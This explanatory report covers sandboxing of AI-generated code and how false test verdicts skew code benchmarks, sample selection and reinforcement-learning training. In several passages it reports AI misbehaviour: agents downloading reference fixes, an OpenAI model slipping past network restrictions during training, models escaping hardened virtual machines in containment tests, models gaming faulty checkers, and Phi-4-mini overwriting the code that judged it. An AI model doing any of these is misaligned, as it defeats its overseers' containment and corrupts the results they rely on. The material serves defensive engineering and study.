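| Firecracker microVM | Own kernel inside a virtual machine | About 100 ms | Hardware support and memory for each machine |

These start-up times are only a rough guide. Wang and Zheng developed Sandlock, and the times may not all cover the same steps. gVisor usually runs containers, so there is no obvious reason for it to start faster than Docker. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, somewhat above the table's figure.

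Start-up time matters most for short programs. Over 100,000 consecutive runs, a start-up time of 300 milliseconds adds more than eight hours, while 6 milliseconds adds ten minutes. For agents that work on whole software projects, preparing the files usually takes much longer than starting the sandbox. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training such agents. Across 3,699 runs, set-up took a median of 7.7 seconds, and more than 275 seconds in the slowest 1%. In a separate comparison, a prebuilt image cut the median set-up time from 36.2 seconds to 1.04.

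MicroVMs also need extra memory, because each runs its own kernel and may hold on to memory while idle. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports tests of agents in Firecracker microVMs on machines with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. One scheduling method let so many microVMs compete for memory that only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded. Fixed settings chosen for each machine avoided all failures but were slower than TenonAgent's own method, which takes memory back from microVMs that are waiting for a model's reply.

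Coding agents on a developer's own computer often run without containers. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex uses the Bubblewrap sandbox on Linux. Codex keeps certain folders read-only, such as the one holding the project's history, even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. Gemini CLI supports several isolation methods, including Docker and gVisor.

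A stronger boundary doesn't protect a password that the harness places inside it. In *Tracekit Box*, the microVM holds only a placeholder. A program on the host replaces the placeholder with the real password in requests to approved addresses, and removes the password from the replies. A generated program that prints all its settings would print only the placeholder.

### A complete design: Klear-CodeTest's Judge sandbox

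Fu and colleagues built a sandbox called Judge for the tests in Klear-CodeTest. It runs contest programs directly on the host's kernel and combines six protections:

- **Privileges.** Judge starts with administrator rights and switches to an unprivileged user before it runs the program. If the switch fails, Judge cancels the run.
- **Resources.** The kernel limits processor time, memory, the size of each file (64 megabytes) and the stack (256 megabytes), which is the memory that keeps track of unfinished function calls.
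- **Network.** The program runs in an empty network namespace.
- **Files.** The whole file system is read-only except for the working folder. Even `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files, is read-only.
- **System calls.** Judge intercepts each call and compares it with a list of permitted ones. It ends the program at the first call that isn't on the list.
- **Monitoring.** During the run, Judge tracks memory, time and system calls, and records events such as an invalid memory access.

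The list allows 78 system calls for C and C++ but 312 for Python, because Python's interpreter needs more. Linux has fewer than 400 on common processors, so the Python filter blocks less than a quarter of them. A Python program's isolation therefore depends mostly on the other protections. For example, even if the filter allows a network request, the program has no network access.

The large stack prevents a common false failure. Suppose a correct C++ program walks through a tree recursively, with one call per level. If each call takes 100 bytes of stack, a chain of 100,000 nodes needs 10 megabytes. The program would crash under the usual Linux limit of 8 megabytes but finish in Judge.

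Fu and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail, a widely used Linux sandbox, on existing Python solutions to problems in CodeContests:

| Tests | Passed in Firejail | Passed in Judge | Time in Firejail | Time in Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, public tests | 74 | 76 | 8.3 s | 7.4 s |
| 1,000 problems, public tests | 821 | 858 | 143.6 s | 133.1 s |
| 8,234 problems, public tests | 6,851 | 7,058 | 1,005.6 s | 901.8 s |
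| All problems, 50 tests each | 6,302 | 6,389 | 18,299 s | 10,642 s |
| All problems, 100 tests each | 6,241 | 6,327 | 28,014 s | 15,514 s |

With the same tests, Judge passed 207 more of the 8,234 problems than Firejail did (2.5%), so the verdict on at least that many problems depended on the sandbox. Fu and colleagues say that general-purpose sandboxes such as Firejail have trouble compiling some programs, but they don't break down the 207 cases. Judge still failed 1,176 problems. If the solutions were correct, these are false failures too, though strict output comparison could have caused many of them.

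Judge saved about 10% of the time on the public tests and 45% with 100 tests per problem, which suggests that it takes less time per test. The comparison measures only speed and verdicts, so it doesn't show which sandbox is harder to escape. Fu and colleagues did not test Judge in reinforcement learning and used Firejail for their own training runs.

### User namespaces and Landlock

Judge needs administrator rights to set up its protections, so a mistake in its own start-up code could be serious. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) trains a model that works by writing shell commands. The paper's sandbox avoids Judge's risk because it needs neither Docker nor administrator rights.

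The isolation uses two kernel features. A user namespace lets an ordinary user create an empty network namespace, which would otherwise require an administrator. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to files. The process lists the folders it will need, and the kernel blocks it and every process it starts from accessing files anywhere else.

Each command goes through these steps:

1. A text filter rejects commands that match known patterns for deleting whole folders or multiplying processes without end.
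2. A launcher starts a new process with no network and an empty input stream.
3. The process sets `no_new_privs` and applies the Landlock rules.
4. It switches to the task's working folder and runs the command.
5. A supervisor collects the output and, if the time limit expires, kills the command and everything it started.

For a process and all its descendants *P*, the design promises

$$\text{writes}(P)\subseteq W,\quad \text{reads}(P)\subseteq W\cup S,\quad \text{net}(P)=\varnothing,\quad \text{time}(P)\le T$$

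where *W* is the working folder, *S* is a fixed set of system folders and *T* is the time limit. The rule on reading is stricter than Judge's. A read-only file system protects files from changes, but Landlock can also hide them.

The text filter is reasonable here because the kernel enforces the file and network rules whether or not the filter recognizes a command. The filter is meant to prevent damage that those rules allow, such as deleting everything in the working folder, but it can reject a correct command that clears a temporary folder. The four promises include no limit on memory or the number of processes, so a harness that copies this design should add both limits.

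The empty input stream suits shell tasks because it stops commands from waiting for someone to type. But it would break contest problems. For example, the correct one-line program for the distinct-values task would crash because there would be no list to read.

*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) notes that Landlock doesn't cover UDP, a network protocol used for short messages, and recommends blocking it by other means. In Su and Wen's design, the empty network namespace blocks UDP. The 2025 paper also reports that every attempt to gain administrator rights with `sudo` from inside a Landlock sandbox failed.

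Older kernels support fewer Landlock rules, so the same program may get weaker protection on another machine. Sandlock checks the version at startup and doesn't run if it is too old.

### Network rules that the agent can't change

A contest program never needs a network, but some agents do. In LEGO-RL, the agent's software runs inside the sandbox and has to contact a model elsewhere for each step, so Du and colleagues use a firewall that allows some connections and blocks the rest.

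The firewall runs in a **sidecar**, a separate helper next to the agent's sandbox with rights the agent lacks. If the rules were inside the sandbox, an agent with administrator rights there could change them. The sidecar can also apply different rules in each phase of a run, such as while the agent works and while the harness tests the result.

Before Du and colleagues added their defenses, they found agents downloading the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%. They don't report the rate afterwards, and they caution that the defenses cover only the problems they observed.

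### How a sandbox makes correct programs fail

Any restriction can block something that a correct program needs:

| Restriction | What the correct program does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Few installed libraries | Imports NumPy, a common library for calculations | Crash when it starts |
| Filter on system calls | Uses a call missing from the list | Crash, or killed by the sandbox |
| Read-only folders | Saves intermediate results in `/tmp` | Crash with a permission error |
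| No network | Downloads data that the task refers to | Crash or timeout |
| Limit on processes | Uses a library that starts several threads | Crash, or a slower run |

The harness may record all of these as ordinary crashes or timeouts, even though the program is correct. Whether the restriction is fair depends on the task. A program that imports NumPy has broken a rule if the problem statement allows only Python's standard library; otherwise, the result is a false failure.

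How a sandbox blocks an action can matter as much as which action it blocks. If a program tries to download something and the firewall rejects the connection, the program gets an immediate error and may continue without the download. If the firewall silently discards the request, the program may wait until the time limit. Many programs can also handle an error from a system call by trying another method, but not if the sandbox kills them at once, as Judge does.

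A program may reserve far more memory than it uses. Sandlock's memory limit counts the reserved amount, which is simple and prevents overuse, but a limit of this kind can stop a Java program that reserves several gigabytes and uses only a fraction of them. Sandlock avoids a similar problem with its process limit by not counting threads.

Tests can depend on the network too. Du and colleagues found graders that needed a network connection and projects that were only partly built. They now include everything a test needs in the image, so its result no longer depends on whether a website is working. They also record a failed set-up as a set-up failure instead of giving the model a zero. The median test run now takes 3.8 seconds instead of 2.7.

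In one training run by Du and colleagues, the average validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 when only 60 of the 172 attempts reached the tests. Most of the others failed during set-up, but the lower score made it look as if the model had become much worse. Across their three main runs, they excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts from training because of timeouts and set-up failures.

The best way to check whether the sandbox causes false failures is to run known correct programs in it, with every restriction in place and the usual number of runs at once. If the sandbox wrongly fails 1% of correct programs, running about 300 independent ones gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The programs should cover every language and include deep recursion, threads, temporary files and the largest inputs. Solutions written by people may still miss sandbox faults that affect generated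 code, for example if models import NumPy more often than people do. Grouping the crashes of generated programs by error message helps to find these faults. Hundreds of identical permission errors across unrelated programming problems probably come from the sandbox.

When a program known to be correct fails in the sandbox, the developers can switch off one restriction at a time until it passes. They should do this only with programs they trust. Correct programs would also pass in a sandbox that blocks nothing, so the developers also need to test it with harmless programs that try to write outside their folder, open a connection or exceed the memory limit.

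### What isolation can't guarantee

Containers, virtual machines and other sandboxes have all had flaws that programs could exploit to escape. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to protect against kernel flaws or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Harness developers therefore have to install security updates and should keep valuable data and passwords off machines that run generated code.

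The program's output also leaves the sandbox, and the software that reads it could have flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after a breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's new requirements also cover software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI also began separating riskier work from the internet, so that one compromised program wouldn't automatically gain wider network access.

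A month later, one of OpenAI's models got past the network restrictions anyway. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that this happened on September 20, during a training task that involved web searches. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

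OpenAI said that its safety case, the documented argument that the training was safe, had taken for granted that the model had no way onto the live internet, and that monitors would notice if it ever got through. The incident involved a highly capable agent with a task that required something like web access, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary contest program would escape. But it illustrates why removing a connection is better than filtering it, and a harness for contest problems can easily remove it.

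OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an offline training environment with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these defenses, and the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

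OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the lasting changes. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. It has introduced safety cases for training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can appear as models improve.

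## What do wrong verdicts do to scores, selection and training?

A benchmark score is the share of programs that pass, whether or not they are correct. Let *p* be the true share of correct programs, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. Correct programs that pass make up a share *pT* of the total, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − *p*)*F*. The observed pass rate is the sum of the two:

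$$r = pT + (1-p)F$$

With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, the harness judges nine programs in ten correctly, but the score can still be far off:

| True share of correct programs | Observed pass rate | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 30% | 34% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% |

A weak model scores too high because nearly all its programs are wrong and one in ten of those passes. A strong model scores too low because more of its correct programs fail than wrong ones pass. When half of a model's programs are correct, the two errors cancel and the score is right, even though one in ten of the passing programs is wrong.

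### Working back to the true score

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{r-F}{T-F}$$

An observed 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 5%.

The correction fails if *T* equals *F*, because correct and wrong programs then pass equally often and the score contains no information about *p*. If the two rates are close, the correction magnifies errors. With *T* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.4, an error of 1 point in the observed score becomes 5 points in the corrected one. The correction is also very sensitive to *F* when scores are low. If the false-pass rate in the example were 12% instead of 10%, the corrected share would be 2.6%, about half the first estimate. At 15% the result would be negative, so either one of the inputs is wrong or the sample was unlucky.

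Estimating the rates takes many programs already known to be correct or wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many are enough. If *T* − *F* is 0.8, about 1,400 correct programs and 1,400 wrong ones are enough to estimate it to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence. If it is 0.4, four times as many of each are enough.

The formula for *r* is exact when *T* and *F* describe the model under test, but researchers often measure both rates on other programs, such as human contest submissions. A larger sample of those programs doesn't fix the problem. The rates also vary between models, even with the same tests, as the HardTests results show.

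### When does the ranking change?

Let *T* be the share of correct programs that pass the tests and *F* the share of incorrect programs that pass. If two models have the same *T* and *F*, and *T* is greater than *F*, the model with more correct programs always has the higher expected score, but wrong verdicts shrink the gap. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 4, and detecting it takes roughly one and a half times as many problems as it would without wrong verdicts.

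Unequal rates can reverse the order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of correct programs | 50% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 5% |
| Observed pass rate | 42.5% | 45.5% |

Model A is better but scores 3 points lower. It would need a true positive rate above 86% to score higher. This could happen if Model A tends to print a label before its answer or imports a library that the sandbox lacks.

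False passes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 95% of correct programs pass for each of two models, but 2% of the first model's wrong programs pass, compared with 15% of the second's. If the first model is right 40% of the time and the second 35%, the first scores 39.2% and the second 43.0%.

### Choosing among many attempts

Even a low false-pass rate causes trouble when a test suite has to pick one program out of many. If each wrong program has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong programs passes is

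$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A model that can't solve any of the problems would therefore have an expected pass@100 of 87%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Suppose 2% of problems have tests so weak that every wrong program passes, and the tests for the other 98% catch every mistake. The average false-pass rate is still 2%, but testing 100 wrong programs per problem produces false passes on only 2% of problems. Real benchmarks lie between this case and full independence.

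Making more attempts raises the chance that some program passes, but it doesn't change how likely a passing program is to be correct. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, every correct program passes the tests, and 2% of wrong programs also pass. The share of passing programs that are correct is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%. If the model keeps trying, it will almost certainly produce a passing program eventually, but about two times out of three that program will be wrong.

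Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limit affects real models. They collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. They selected programs with the original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus suites to check which of those were correct. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. In many cases, the correct share of a weaker model's passing programs was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so the weaker model could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

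Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile programs whose errors the tests happen to miss. But weaker models would have more wrong programs among those that pass even if *F* were the same for every model.

Late passes are also less trustworthy than early ones, because the model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts and the hard ones remain. The paper includes a simple calculation of this effect, with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the search stops at the first pass. For a problem still unsolved at each attempt, the chances are:

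| Attempt | Problem is easy | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should make at most two attempts, even if computing is free.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in real programs. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. If a false pass does enough harm, it is better not to use the model at all. When false passes did little harm, the best number varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not explain why. These were 2024 models on easy benchmarks, so the exact numbers are dated, but the limit applies to any model whose tests let wrong programs through.

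False failures harm selection less than false passes do, because the model can generate another program. Trying again doesn't help if a faulty test rejects every correct program.

Later research has looked at checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, which lets the user choose how strict to be. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checking errors, cites a theoretical result that the best achievable accuracy depends on how the checker behaves at its strictest settings, where almost no wrong answers pass. Experiments with only a few attempts can't predict it. The review also cites evidence that stronger models make fewer mistakes but that these can be harder to catch. In one study, the share of wrong answers rejected by a checker with no reference answer fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

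### How do wrong verdicts enter training?

The simplest way to train on test results is to keep the programs that pass and teach the model to imitate them. If the tests pass 90% of correct programs (*T* = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (*F* = 0.1), and the model is right 5% of the time, about two thirds of the programs in the training set would be wrong.

Reinforcement learning instead has the model write new programs as it improves. Many projects use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several programs for the same problem and the training software compares each reward with the group's average. Programs above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Suppose the model writes eight programs, two of them correct. Before GRPO rescales them, the differences from the average are:

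| Verdicts | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| All right | +0.75 each | −0.25 each |
| One false pass | +0.625 each | +0.625 for one, −0.375 for the other five |
| One false failure | +0.875 for one, −0.125 for the other | −0.125 each |
| Two false failures | 0 | 0 |

A false pass trains the model to write a wrong program more often, and a false failure trains it to write a correct one less often. If all eight programs for a problem get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens when a faulty test rejects every correct program or when the tests are so weak that every program passes.

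### Random errors

Correct programs earn an average reward of *T* and wrong ones an average of *F*, so the signal that separates them is *T* − *F*. *Rate or Fate?* works out how this affects GRPO if errors strike at random. In its simplest version, the chance *p* of a correct answer to a given problem changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{T-F}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* sets the size of each training step and *r* is the observed pass rate. If *T* is greater than *F*, the model improves. If they are equal, it drifts without direction, and if *T* is smaller, it gets worse. Errors should therefore slow training without changing where it ends, as long as correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. The equation also shows that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because *p* is then zero.

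The same paper tests the theory on 10,239 Python problems. The researchers treated the unit-test results as correct, flipped some of them at random, and trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps, five times per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Wrong programs that pass (*F*) | Correct programs that fail (1 − *T*) | *T* − *F* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
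| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model still improved when the tests wrongly failed 70% of its correct programs. False passes did more harm than false failures at the same *T* − *F*, which fits the equation. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the square root in the equation is 0.19 with only false failures and 0.44 with only false passes, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false failures. False failures should become the more harmful error once the model solves most problems, but these runs ended long before that.

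They also ended too early to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. Real training has a limited budget too, and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, random errors lower final accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

They fix this by applying the score correction to each reward. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, a pass counts as 1.125 and a failure as −0.125, so correct programs average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO's usual rescaling would cancel this change, so they adjust that too. On school mathematics problems with 10% false passes and 20% false failures, a variant of the method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% with perfect rewards.

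The gains on code were smaller. El Mansouri and colleagues trained on APPS with a reward model that judged programs without running them. It passed 53% of wrong programs and failed 23% of correct ones. The correction raised one model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

Other experiments also found that training can tolerate some random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes flipping unit-test results during training on coding problems. The paper reports that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the error-free run when up to 15% of results were flipped for whole groups of programs at once. Flipping the results of 10% of individual programs lowered the reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

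Gupta and Joshi also report a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts slow learning at worst at that level.

Results with Qwen models need particular care. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have *T* = *F*, so they should teach nothing, and models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The test questions may have been in Qwen's training data, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the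 survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance for errors may partly reflect Qwen's earlier training.

*TinyV* (2025) proves that false failures slow training by reducing how much a model can learn from each step. It audited 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Having a small language model recheck rejected answers during training raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

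### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A timeout on a busy machine can affect almost any program, so the model can do little to cause or avoid it. A weak checker makes the same mistake whenever a program has a certain feature, and training can make that feature more common. With substring matching, for example, a program passes if it prints every number up to the length of the list. If a model ever tries this, training encourages it to do it again.

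Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors in a controlled setting. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. The survey by Gupta and Joshi gives the final scores for two of the faults:

| Checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| No fault | 85.6% |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
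| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model began its answer with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving because it got the full reward whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and then make up the result, since it could not run the code. This replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked before.

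The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. A model that rarely writes "python" gets few false passes at first, but the number grows as training rewards the word. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much the word raised its reward. When a trigger caused a false pass only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and learning stalled. The numeric tolerance in APPS is much tighter, but it too can pass a wrong answer that is close to the right one.

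Consistent false failures were usually less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then improved almost as usual. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

Using a perfect checker occasionally during training helped only partly. With one at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

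### What do weak tests do in practice?

Egashira and colleagues designed their faults to be easy to find. Ordinary weak tests may be harder to exploit, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines this directly. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks in two ways, with five runs of 400 steps each. One group used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra EvalPlus tests, about 105 per task. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before the main runs began.

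The original tests exaggerated the model's progress, with a training reward 8.37 points higher than with the extra tests. Training with these weak tests did little measurable harm to performance on new tasks, where the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The analysis makes a difference of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

This was true even though false passes were common. On the tasks with weak tests, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. A review of all 2,821 of these programs found that about half were wrong, while most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or the time limit. But as training went on, the model didn't write more wrong programs that passed, and it had already made the same mistakes before training. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick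 to learn. The study covers only small models and short training, and a stronger model might find tricks that these did not.

Tests can also be too weak to provide a useful training signal. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen coding model on 10,000 problems from the synthetic KodCode collection. Nearly every program soon passed, so most groups provided no signal, and the model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing problems that were easy or had too few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and adding better tests raised it to 19.4%. The 1.9-point gain from better tests is similar to the gains from CodeContests+.

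The damage is much greater if a program can interfere with the harness. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the code that judged its programs. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Finding weak tests before training starts takes little compute. In the MBPP study, the researchers had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This count closely predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false passes.
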